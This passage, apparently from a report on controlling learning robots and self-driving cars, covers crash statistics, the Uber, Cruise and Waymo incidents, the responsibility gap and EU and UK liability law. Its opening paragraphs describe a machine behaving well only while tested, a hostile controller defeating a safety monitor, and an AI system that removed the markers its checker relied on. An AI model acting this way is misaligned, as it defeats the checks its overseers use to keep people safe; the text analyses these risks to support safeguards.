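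Testing would fail first, because the calculation of failure-free miles assumes that the machine behaves the same way during the test as afterwards. A machine that could recognise a test and behave well until it was over might complete 275 million perfect miles, but those miles would not be evidence that the next one would be safe. Further training on safety labels has the same weakness, because it rewards the behaviour that the labels record.

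The barrier condition's guarantee covers the worst command that any controller could give, even a hostile one, as long as the controller cannot change the monitor, deceive its sensors or find a hazard that nobody specified. A hostile controller would look for these weaknesses. It could push a cupboard into someone without the robot touching them, or steer the arm into a position where Agarwal's monitor finds no safe command and lets the original one through. Accidents rarely lead to such positions, so good performance against mistakes is weak evidence that the monitor would withstand a deliberate search.

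Separation monitoring in a factory is the hardest of these methods to defeat, provided that the scanner and the brakes have their own wiring. If the controller sends its commands through a circuit it cannot alter, it cannot keep the motors running once that circuit opens. The protection disappears if the learning system can rewrite the monitor's software. One descendant of the Darwin Gödel Machine defeated a check in a similar way, by removing the markers that the checking program relied on. Engineers therefore have to prevent both the controller and the process that updates the controller from altering the monitor.

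The operator of a humanoid robot has to rely on the machine to some extent, because its balancing software must keep running during a safe stop. If that software is part of the learned controller, the operator must either cut the power and let the robot fall or trust the controller to sit it down.

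## What accidents with working robots show

Industrial robots have been killing people for more than forty years, and the behavior that caused the deaths was usually not learned. In 1979 a robot arm that retrieved parts at an American car plant struck and killed a worker. It kept retrieving parts, and nobody found the body for half an hour.

The best American count is Larry Layne's *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (2023). Layne, a researcher at the federal institute for workplace safety (NIOSH), found 41 deaths in those 26 years, fewer than two a year. In 34 cases the robot was fixed in one place, and in 32 of the 41 it hit or trapped someone while moving under its own power. At least 24 of the people died during maintenance, often while clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault.

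The true number may be higher. The national records of fatal injuries have no separate code for robots, so Layne searched short written descriptions for words such as "robot" and "driverless" and kept only the cases he could confirm. Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways* reports that researchers at the same institute had earlier counted 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015, about 50% more than Layne found, over a shorter period. Neither count gives the risk per robot. Deaths in Layne's count stayed between seven and nine per five- or six-year period, while yearly installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. This suggests that each robot became less dangerous, but confirming it would require knowing the number of robots in American workplaces.

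Injuries are more common than deaths. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents that injured robot operators in South Korea between 2009 and 2019, 355 of them in manufacturing. Manufacturers used 89% of the country's industrial robots, so on these figures a factory robot was roughly three times as likely to injure its operator as a robot elsewhere. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, which analyses severe injuries that American employers reported, recommends safety systems that can detect a single hand or foot, and measures to make finger amputations less severe. A scanner that detects only a whole person approaching would not help someone whose hand is already inside the machine.

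Few of the deaths involved mobile robots. In one that did, a laser-guided forklift restarted and crushed a worker who was trying to remove debris from it. Layne notes that in this accident, as in the other fatal ones the institute investigated, nobody had properly cut the power and locked it off. People often approach a robot because it has stopped, and they may be unable to tell whether it has no power or is only waiting for a sensor to clear.

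### Driverless cars and human drivers

Driverless cars provide much better statistics than factory robots, because researchers can compare their crashes per mile with those of human drivers. They are also more like the adaptive robots that the practical control problem concerns, because they rely heavily on machine learning to recognise their surroundings.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund, compared crashes by human drivers and by driverless cars from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, in the same four cities from 2021 to 2024. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile. Counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police, they had 64 in about 50 million miles, compared with about 200 at the human rate. With so few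 crashes, the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 59 to 75%. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

Deciding which crashes to compare was harder. Companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, while human drivers fail to report around half of their crashes. The researchers therefore read the companies' reports and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported. If many drivers would in practice not have reported those crashes, the study understates Waymo's advantage.

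Waymo publishes its own figures, which by June 2026 covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It claims 82% fewer crashes with injuries, close to the 81% that IIHS found, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, about 3 where human drivers would have had 58. Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers in the areas where it operates, giving extra weight to the streets it uses most and leaving out freeways. It raises the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes, but without that adjustment the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. Waymo researchers published the method in a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which covered the first 56.7 million miles.

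Both comparisons include drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so they show that Waymo's cars do better than current traffic, which is a lower standard than a careful driver. Waymo also says its cars have not driven far enough to give a statistically significant result on deaths. At the national death rate used in RAND's calculation, human drivers would have had only about three fatal accidents over that distance.

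The good results also come from a single company. Other operators must report crashes but not miles driven, so IIHS could count 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, but could not calculate a crash rate.

### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal blame, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car, a modified Volvo, was travelling at about 44 miles an hour when its radar first detected her.

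| Seconds before impact | What the system took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | An unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | A vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | A vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | A vehicle and an unknown object by turns | Nowhere, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | A bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | A bicycle | Along the next lane |
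| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Nowhere |
| 1.2 | A bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors worked, and the system tracked the woman until the crash. But whenever it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so although she was walking steadily across the road, it repeatedly treated her as a new object with no history of movement. The designers had also not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its human operators to watch for them and the operators met them routinely.

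When the system finally recognised the emergency, it held off braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During the delay, the system was supposed to check the hazard or the operator was supposed to take over, but no alarm alerted the operator. The system also had a rule against braking hard merely to soften a crash it could not avoid. It sounded an alarm 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour.

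Removing the delay would not have been enough by itself. The car was about 22 metres away from her when the delay began, travelling at 19.3 metres a second. Uber limited braking to 7 metres per second every second, which would have reduced the impact speed to

√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22.3) ≈ 7.8 metres a second

or about 17 miles an hour, if the brakes had reached full force at once. But Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, to avoid a jerky ride. With that limit, the car would still have hit her at about 35 miles an hour. Uber later allowed braking to build up four times as fast, and the same calculation then gives about 23.

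The Volvo already had a separate system that could brake for pedestrians, much like the safety monitors that engineers add to robot arms. It switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars might interfere and there was no rule for which braking command took priority if they conflicted. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to under 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed perfect sensors. Still, by December 2018 engineers had solved both problems that kept the systems from running together, by changing the frequency of Uber's radars and deciding which braking command should take priority.

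The operator could have prevented the crash. The woman was in clear view for at least 5.6 seconds, but the operator looked down 6 seconds before impact and looked up again with about 1 second left. She told investigators she had been attending to the car's tablet. Phone records showed her account had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's weak safety management as a contributing one. Uber had cut the crew in each car from two people to one a few months earlier, which let it run more cars. It had a camera pointed at the operator but rarely checked the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed hers before the crash.

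Uber gave the investigators the car's data and stopped testing on public roads for nine months. When it resumed, it put two operators in each car and added a camera that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. The software now kept an object's history after reclassifying it, and braked without the delay. The company also set up a separate safety department, which it had lacked when the woman died.

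### San Francisco, October 2023

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked too late to avoid hitting her. It stopped, then started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet and reaching 7.7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the firm's report appeared in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The engineers found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. It had also failed to recognise that the woman was under the car, although her legs were partly visible to a camera. Pulling over makes sense after a minor side impact because it clears the lane for other traffic. But the engineers concluded that an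 attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and found out what had happened before driving on.

Nobody was in the car to stop it. If it sped up and slowed down evenly, it covered the 20 feet in about three and a half seconds, too little time for somebody in a distant office to understand the pictures and send a command.

More than a hundred Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the next day. Cruise decided to show the officials a video without explaining it, but a poor internet connection interrupted some of the showings and nobody from the company described the dragging. California's motor vehicle department later said it had seen only the part of the video up to the car's first stop. Cruise's first written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, also left out the dragging.

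A software update could correct the car's mistake, but Cruise never recovered from failing to tell officials about it. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise then recalled 950 cars to change how their software responded to a collision, and its chief executive resigned. In 2024 the company paid $1.5 million in a settlement with NHTSA and $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge of submitting a false report. General Motors ended its funding of the robotaxi business that December.

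### Austin, January 2026

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and extended stop signs, because children may be crossing the road. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a news report showed a Waymo car passing such a bus in Atlanta (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes by the time Waymo issued a recall in December, according to Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). The recall updated the software of 3,067 vehicles.

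The update did not end the problem. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin on the morning of 12 January:

1. A school bus stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop signs extended.
2. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped. It was the first vehicle to do so.
3. Three cars driven by people passed the bus in the lane beside it.
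4. The Waymo car asked a remote assistant in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?"
5. Another human driver passed the bus.
6. The assistant answered "No".
7. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop signs were still out, and the car behind it followed.

Six vehicles broke the law, five of them with human drivers. The robot came closest to obeying it, and would have obeyed it by staying where it was. A human assistant gave the wrong answer, but Waymo designed a system in which one wrong answer could send the car past a visible stop sign. Waymo could have required a second opinion before the car moved, or made the car wait until the signs folded away. The preliminary findings do not explain why the assistant answered "No" or what the assistant could see.

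Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports about two dozen school bus violations by Waymo's cars in Austin by January, none involving a collision. It quotes Waymo's chief safety officer as confident that the company's cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. That may be true, but the number of violations isn't enough to test it. A test would also require the number of stopped buses that Waymo's cars met and the same figure for human drivers.

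Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, says the December recall did not completely fix the problem. Another Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin on 25 March while children were boarding, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. Updating thousands of cars at once is quicker than retraining thousands of drivers, but an incomplete fix leaves every car with the same fault.

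### Errors of learning and errors of design

The changing labels in Tempe look like an error of machine learning. A person would have seen a woman with a bicycle, but the system kept switching between categories that described her badly. Erasing her tracking history with each new label was ordinary software design, as were the braking delay and the limits on braking. Disconnecting the Volvo system was also a design choice, while the single operator and the unwatched recordings were failures of staffing and management. Better recognition might have saved the woman, but so might several changes unrelated to machine learning.

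The division is less clear in San Francisco. The car misidentified the kind of collision and lost track of the woman, and either error could have come from learned software or from rules that engineers wrote. Pulling over after a minor collision was a design choice, and it was safe only if the car had correctly identified the collision and located everyone. Cruise's silence about the dragging was entirely a human failure.

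In Austin, the car's learned perception was at least good enough to make it stop and request help. A person made the known error on 12 January, and the system had no second check to catch it. The other school bus cases may have different causes.

The forklift, the Cruise robotaxi and the Waymo car all stopped, then wrongly moved again while the reason for stopping was still there: a worker beside the forklift, a woman under the robotaxi and children boarding the bus. Stopping is usually safe for a car or a forklift, but the machine, or somebody in charge of it, then has to decide when it can move again, and that decision may take more understanding than the decision to stop.

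In a second Waymo case, the car restarted more cautiously. It struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica in January 2026, and the child reported minor injuries. A remote assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*. NHTSA is investigating whether the car had been careful enough so close to a school (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026).

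These accidents are weaker evidence about robots that keep learning while they work. Most of the machines in Layne's count appear to have been traditional industrial robots, and there is no public evidence that the Uber, Cruise or Waymo cars were changing their own settings as they drove. Their developers changed the software between journeys. The school bus recall is therefore the closest of these cases to the problem of robots changing after release, and that update was meant to make the cars safer.

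### Safer on average

The accidents show that losing control of a machine for a few seconds can be fatal, even when the machine has no superhuman intelligence and cannot copy itself. The Uber car could not reliably tell a pedestrian from a vehicle. Investigators did not find that any of these machines was trying to escape control.

But if Waymo's figures are right, its cars had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. A city that banned them after the school bus incidents would probably have more injuries on its roads. The practical control problem is real, but on this evidence a well-run fleet of driverless cars can be safer than the human drivers it replaces, even if control over it is imperfect. The same can't be assumed of a badly run fleet, because these comparisons include no crash rates for Uber or Cruise, whose cars caused two of the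 best-known accidents.

Averages are also less informative about rare failures that affect many machines together, such as a faulty update. Waymo estimates that its cars have avoided 55 crashes with serious injuries or deaths. A bad update would cancel that benefit if it caused 55 such crashes among the 3,067 cars in the December recall, or about one for every 56 cars. Nothing like this has happened, and a company could probably stop its fleet after the first few crashes. But 271 million miles driven with many earlier versions of the software are limited evidence about the safety of the next version.

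The record provides even less evidence about human extinction. None of these machines copied itself or designed a successor, so neither the Tempe crash nor Waymo's low crash rate tests the extinction argument.

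## Who answers for a robot that has learned

Uber settled with the victim's family within two weeks of the Tempe crash. Prosecutors later found no basis for charging the company with a crime, but they charged the car's operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. There were human decisions to judge in that case, because people had chosen the braking delay and the operator was supposed to be watching the road. Responsibility is harder to assign when a robot hurts somebody by doing something it learned after its maker sold it.

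### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that in some of these cases nobody can fairly be held responsible for the harm. His argument has five steps.

1. People are responsible for an event only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose between alternatives.
2. Somebody has that control over an ordinary machine. The maker specifies what it does, and the operating manual passes control to the user, who accepts responsibility by using the machine as specified.
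3. A machine that learns in use changes the rules by which it acts. Its maker can neither predict its behaviour nor read what it has learned, and its user often cannot supervise it closely enough to step in.
4. Some of its actions are therefore outside anybody's control, and it would be unjust to hold anybody responsible for them.
5. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

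He concluded that traditional ways of assigning responsibility leave a gap, which morality and law have to address.

One of Matthias's examples is a robot dog. Sony had sold one called AIBO since 1999, and researchers had shown that it could learn new ways of walking. Matthias imagines an advanced version that experiments with its gait, finds that galloping saves battery power, and collides with a small child. The maker did not program the dog to gallop, and the parents did nothing more than switch on a toy.

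In his view, better programming would not eliminate such errors. A machine that learns by trial and error has to try things that may fail, and in a changing environment it has to keep doing so. He gives the example of sixteen lifts in a 90-floor tower during a week-long conference on the 34th floor. The lifts should learn to wait at that floor and unlearn the habit when the conference ends.

The weak point is the move from step 3 to step 4, because a maker can control behaviour without predicting it. Sony could have limited the dog's speed indoors without imagining a gallop. Safety monitors for robot arms likewise limit whatever command the learned controller gives. But nobody can set a limit for a hazard nobody has thought of, and Matthias's argument remains strong for those hazards.

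### A foreseeable kind of accident

Critics reply that makers and users accept a foreseeable kind of risk, even if they can't foresee the particular accident. Suppose a company has 5,000 robots at work, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of injuring somebody in a given year. The chance of a year without any injuries is

(1 − 0.001)^5,000 ≈ e^(−5) ≈ 0.7%

The company doesn't know who will get hurt or how, but it can be more than 99% sure that somebody will. It had full control over the decision to sell the robots anyway.

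Matthias anticipated part of this reply in his footnotes, where he allows that a maker may be responsible for failing to warn buyers of the dangers. But he denies that statistics settle the question, because knowing that 97% of lifts run almost perfectly guarantees nothing about the next mistake.

The company must answer for its decision to take the risk, but it isn't to blame for five injuries merely because it expected five. If it took every reasonable precaution and the robots prevent more injuries than they cause, selling them may have been the right decision. Some accidents have no culprit, with or without robots. Matthias himself describes a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars into a hole during a sandstorm, because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. Nobody blames the technician, and society bears the loss. The child in the other example, however, needs medical care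 that somebody has to pay for, regardless of blame.

### Paying without blame

Under strict liability, people must pay for certain kinds of harm even if they were not at fault. In Germany, for example, the owner of a pet dog that bites a child is liable however carefully they trained it. The same rule for robot dogs would cover Matthias's case, and no court would have to decide whether anyone could have foreseen the gallop. Matthias overlooks this solution partly because he treats moral and legal responsibility together. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, point out that strict liability requires only simple, causal control. Criminal guilt usually also requires knowledge, intention and an opportunity to act differently.

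Strict liability can also encourage precautions that a court might never have demanded. Suppose a sensor costs €2,000 and lowers a robot's chance of causing a €500,000 injury from 1% to 0.2%. The expected saving in compensation is

(0.01 − 0.002) × €500,000 = €4,000

A company that pays for every injury will therefore fit the sensor, but one that pays only when a court finds it careless may leave it out if it expects that no judge will understand the learned controller well enough to see that the sensor was needed.

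Money doesn't solve everything. A company can treat compensation as a running cost and never find out why its robots hurt people. Philosophers have since divided Matthias's single gap into four:

- a **culpability gap**, when nobody deserves blame for the harm;
- a **moral accountability gap**, when the people involved can't explain to the victim what happened and why;
- a **public accountability gap**, when companies or officials can't give the public an adequate account;
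- an **active responsibility gap**, when the people who build and use a machine don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or aren't able to fulfil it.

Matthias was mainly concerned with culpability, but the culpability gap may be the least harmful of the four. The active responsibility gap is worse because it allows the next accident to happen. Records and investigations can help with the two accountability gaps, but closing the active responsibility gap requires giving people clear duties before the robot starts work.

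### Tracking and tracing

Meaningful human control is an attempt to design machines so that these gaps do not arise. The term comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where campaigners were using it by 2013. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned it into two conditions that a machine must meet, and hoped designers of civilian machines such as self-driving cars would use these conditions too.

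**Tracking** means that the machine responds to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts around it. The idea is partly borrowed from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a person knows something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. Applied to a robot near a walkway, the condition is roughly this:

- if somebody were in its path, it would stop;
- if the path were clear, it would carry on.

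Both statements have to hold in many circumstances, not only those the engineers tested. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in them. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a robot that had learned to stop for yellow safety vests would seem to work well until a visitor arrived without one.

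**Tracing** means that at least one person involved in designing or using the machine understands what it can do and accepts responsibility for it. That person need not be in control when an accident happens. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely but is still responsible for choosing to drink. Similarly, pilots should check before take-off that their aircraft's automatic systems will let them do their duty, and designers should make that check possible.

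On this account, having a human present isn't enough, because somebody who presses a button whenever a light comes on has little real control. The Waymo assistant who answered "No" about the school bus in Austin helped cause the violation, but whether they had meaningful control depends on what the pictures showed and how much time the assistant had to study them.

The two conditions don't settle whose reasons should prevail when people disagree. In a warehouse, the manager may want short journeys and the workers may want the robots to keep well away from them. A machine can track the reasons of its designers or of legislators, so it need not always do what its user wants. It can also meet both conditions while serving a bad purpose. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, also finds an ambiguity in existing accounts of such control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven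 ask that tracking meet a reasonable threshold of reliability, but they don't say what that threshold is. Eiben and colleagues apply the idea of meaningful human control to evolving robots, where people would have only indirect control and the threshold would be even harder to set. Engineers need firmer limits, and some of them come from the law.

### The Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, sets new rules for industrial machines. It replaces a 2006 directive and is due to apply from 20 January 2027. According to its preamble, some machines can now learn new actions. Before selling such a machine, the maker must assess the risks of planned software updates and of any "intended evolution of its behaviour". The maker is therefore responsible for considering what the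 machine may learn after it is sold.

The detailed requirements are in an annex. For machines with "self-evolving behaviour" that work with some autonomy, they include the following:

- The control system must not let the machine act outside its defined task and movement space.
- Neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase.
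- People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.
- The machine must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, and those data must remain available for a year. A log of safety software versions must remain available for five years after each upload.

The limit on movement is a practical answer to Matthias. The maker doesn't have to predict every route a robot might learn, only to stop it from leaving a defined area. The protection this gives depends on how the maker defines the area. If it is the entire warehouse floor, the robot can still enter a pedestrian walkway that crosses it.

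Makers can check most machines themselves, but an outside body has to assess those in six higher-risk categories. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, the list includes vehicle lifts and safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour". The rule covers a learning robot only if the part that learns performs a safety function, meaning that it carries out a protective measure and its failure could increase a risk. A robot with a learned route planner and a conventional safety scanner may therefore need no outside assessment, because the scanner provides the protection. But if the planner alone keeps the robot away from people, it performs a safety function and an outside body should assess it. This gives makers a good reason to keep the safety monitor separate from the parts that learn.

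The wording is less clear about a neural network that learned to recognise people before it was sold and has not changed since. The European Union exempts software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and only carries out programmed functions. A fixed network no longer evolves, but nobody programmed its functions in the ordinary sense. The outside check would be useful for safety whether or not the network keeps learning, since a fixed one can also miss people in conditions unlike its training.

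The regulation also requires anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine after buying it to have the machine assessed again and take on the maker's duties. A change counts as substantial only if the maker did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and it makes certain further protection necessary, such as guards that require changes to the safety control system. When a machine learns in a way its maker planned, the change is therefore not a substantial modification, and the original maker remains responsible for it.

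This definition suits mechanical changes better than learned ones. If somebody replaces a robot's route software with a more dangerous version, the obvious remedy may be to retrain the new version or restore the old one. Neither remedy involves a guard or a stronger frame, so the change might not count as substantial even though it made the robot less safe.

### The delayed AI rules

A learned safety component could also have fallen directly under the EU's AI Act, leaving machine makers with two overlapping sets of rules. In July 2026, the EU removed most of the overlap with an amending law known as the AI omnibus. The European Commission must now add the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to the Machinery Regulation, and these additions are due to apply by 2 August 2028. They are to include risk management, human oversight, logs, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents.

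The omnibus also postponed the AI Act's own high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. For about 18 months, makers of learning robots must therefore meet the Machinery Regulation without the additional AI requirements. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an analysis by a French organisation that studies occupational risks, stresses that the existing safety requirements still apply in full during this period. It adds that the change's effect will depend on what the Commission writes. In the meantime, makers can use technical standards written for the AI Act if those cover the relevant requirements.

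### Defects that appear after sale

The Machinery Regulation governs what companies may sell. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers compensation for people who get hurt. Member states must apply it to products sold after 9 December 2026. The directive explicitly treats software as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless.

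A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning after sale. The preamble adds that a maker who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. For compensation, this nearly closes the gap Matthias described, because the robot dog's maker could no longer escape liability simply by showing that nobody had programmed the gallop.

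Makers could traditionally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably appeared only after the sale. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of a safety update, where these were under their control. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control can become liable in the maker's place.

The directive also makes such claims easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. It can presume the product was defective if the company refuses, or if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of injury. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely.

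Makers can still avoid liability if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. It could matter for a novel failure, but it should rarely help when a robot has exploited an obvious omission in its goal, since researchers have known about that kind of failure for years.

### Approving changes in advance

The United States uses a different method for medical devices that rely on machine learning. A maker can give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a predetermined change control plan when it applies to sell a device. The plan describes the changes the maker intends to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application. Most other significant changes still need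 one. Congress gave the agency explicit authority to approve these plans in December 2022.

Suppose a company sells software that measures the heart in ultrasound images. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners, as long as the measurement error stays below a fixed limit on images the software wasn't trained on. The FDA can examine that limit before any patient depends on the result. Under the Machinery Regulation, by contrast, the maker of a learning robot may be able to assess the robot's planned changes without outside review.

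Advance approval is limited because the plan can include only changes that somebody has thought of. Such approval works best when the maker retrains a device, tests the new version and then releases it. If a robot changes its behaviour every hour, there is no time for such a test unless the test runs automatically and can block the change.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 puts more emphasis on naming a responsible organisation. Before a car can legally drive itself, a company must become its authorised self-driving entity and answer for how it drives, including after software updates. The government must set a safety standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers. While the car drives itself, the person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for most driving offences. If nobody in the car is responsible for taking over, a licensed operator must oversee the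 journey. The Act also makes it a crime to withhold certain safety information from the authorities, a rule aimed at the kind of omission that led Cruise to lose its good standing in California.

Compensation falls under a separate British law from 2018. The insurer pays the victim of a crash caused by a self-driving car and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, so the victim doesn't have to wait while the maker, the software company and the owner argue about the cause. When the Automated Vehicles Act passed in 2024, the government expected the full system to begin in 2026, but it later moved the date to the second half of 2027.

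### A robot in the walkway

Imagine that a European warehouse buys forty new delivery robots in March 2027. The robots plan their own routes and learn from journey times, as their maker intended. In May, one robot learns that crossing a pedestrian walkway saves 12 seconds a trip. It takes the new route about 50 times a shift, until it comes round the end of a rack and breaks a worker's ankle. The robot detected the worker and braked, but the rack had hidden them from each other until they were less than a metre apart.

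Before the sale, the maker had to consider that the robots would learn new routes, and had to keep them inside a defined movement space. The warehouse company also had a duty, because European law requires employers to assess the risks of equipment where people use it, and member states may add rules to protect workers who use machinery. The maker knew that routes could change but didn't know where people walked, and the warehouse manager, who did, may not have known that routes could change. This is an active responsibility gap. The companies could have closed it easily by marking the walkway on the robots' map as an area that the planner cannot enter.

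Under a plan like the FDA's, the maker might have promised to test every new route planner on 3,000 simulated trips and reject it if a robot entered a walkway even once. Passing would give 95% confidence that the true rate was below about one entry in 1,000 trips. But forty robots making 50 trips each per shift would make 2,000 trips in total, so a planner that passed could still cause about two entries every shift. A fixed boundary on the map would give better protection than this test, provided that the robots' position estimates were always accurate.

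The maker had to make it possible to record the robot's safety decisions. The records should show when the scanner detected the worker and when the brakes came on. They may not show why the robot was in the walkway, because the maker might not have classed the route planner as part of the safety system. The regulation also allows these records to be used only to show the authorities that the machine complied with the rules. The injured worker would probably need a court order under the Product Liability Directive to see them.

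Only the scanner and brakes could have stopped the robot in the final second, but anybody who checked its routes could have stopped it during the previous weeks. If, for example, the robot has a one-in-2,000 chance of hitting somebody on each crossing, the chance of an injury before the next check depends on how often somebody checks the routes.

| Time between checks | Crossings | Chance of an injury first |
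|---|---|---|
| One shift | 50 | 2.5% |
| Five shifts | 250 | 12% |
| Forty shifts | 2,000 | 63% |

None of the European rules described here sets such an interval, so the maker and the employer must choose one. After the accident, the employer should take the robot out of use and check the other thirty-nine. If the design does not meet the safety requirements, the maker must immediately correct, withdraw or recall the robots, and must inform the authorities of the danger. Robots in other warehouses may have learned similar shortcuts.

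In many European countries, compulsory accident insurance pays for an injured worker's treatment and part of the lost wages, regardless of who was at fault. In Germany, a worker usually cannot sue the employer unless the employer caused the injury deliberately. The insurer or the worker can still claim against the robot's maker, and the result would depend on why the robot was able to enter the walkway.

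| Cause | Who would probably bear the cost |
|---|---|
| The maker's software could ignore areas marked as closed | The maker, because the product was defective |
| The manager left the walkway off the map despite clear instructions | The accident insurer, and in some countries the employer |
| The map had no way to mark a walkway | The maker, because a reasonable buyer would expect one |
| The warehouse installed another company's route software | The software company if its product was defective, and possibly the warehouse if it substantially modified the robot |

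A British-style system would name one company in advance to answer for the robots' driving. An insurer would pay the worker before anyone had established the cause, though the companies would still have to resolve their dispute.

**Blame.** The robot's route responded to journey times but not to the presence of people, so it failed the tracking condition. Tracing is possible only if somebody understood both how the planner learned and where people walked. If nobody did, there may be no individual to blame, although the maker and the employer would still have to explain why they never exchanged this information. The manager could be blamed if workers had reported robots in the walkway three times and the manager had kept the robots running to meet a delivery target, because no understanding of the learning software was needed to know that somebody was likely to get hurt.

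## Does the singularity story draw attention from the practical problem?

According to the distraction argument, talk of machine-caused extinction draws attention and money away from hazards that engineers, inspectors and courts can deal with now, such as a delivery robot that learns to cut across a walkway. People who make this argument usually also believe that extinction is too improbable to guide action and that solving the practical problem is the best preparation for anything worse.

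The claims about extinction, attention and preparation need different evidence. The probability of extinction depends mostly on what machines will be able to do. Whether the singularity story draws attention from the practical problem depends on how readers, researchers, legislators and funders respond to it, and it could do so even if extinction were likely. Whether practical work is the best preparation depends on how well the methods that control an ordinary robot would work on a far more capable machine. The last two claims are also in tension, because if practical work is the best preparation, people who fear extinction have a reason to fund it.

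### Improbable enough to ignore

Bringsjord, the logician who told Scientific American that machines follow the logic of their programs, also replied to Joy's essay, arguing that its case about AI and robotics fails. In his view, the future may be dark, but Joy's reasoning doesn't show that it will be, and people should fear what some of them may do with robots more than the robots themselves. The second half of the Kaczynski passage that disturbed Joy describes this kind of danger. In it, the machines obey a tiny elite who no longer need anyone else's work and may exterminate everyone else or keep them as something like domestic animals.

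In a footnote, Bringsjord offered a separate argument against human-level machines. Scientists had been trying to build one since 1950, and after more than fifty years they had no machine that could converse as well as a sharp toddler. Language models have since made that evidence obsolete. He said, correctly, that his case against Joy did not depend on this argument, but it shows how quickly an argument from slow progress can go out of date.

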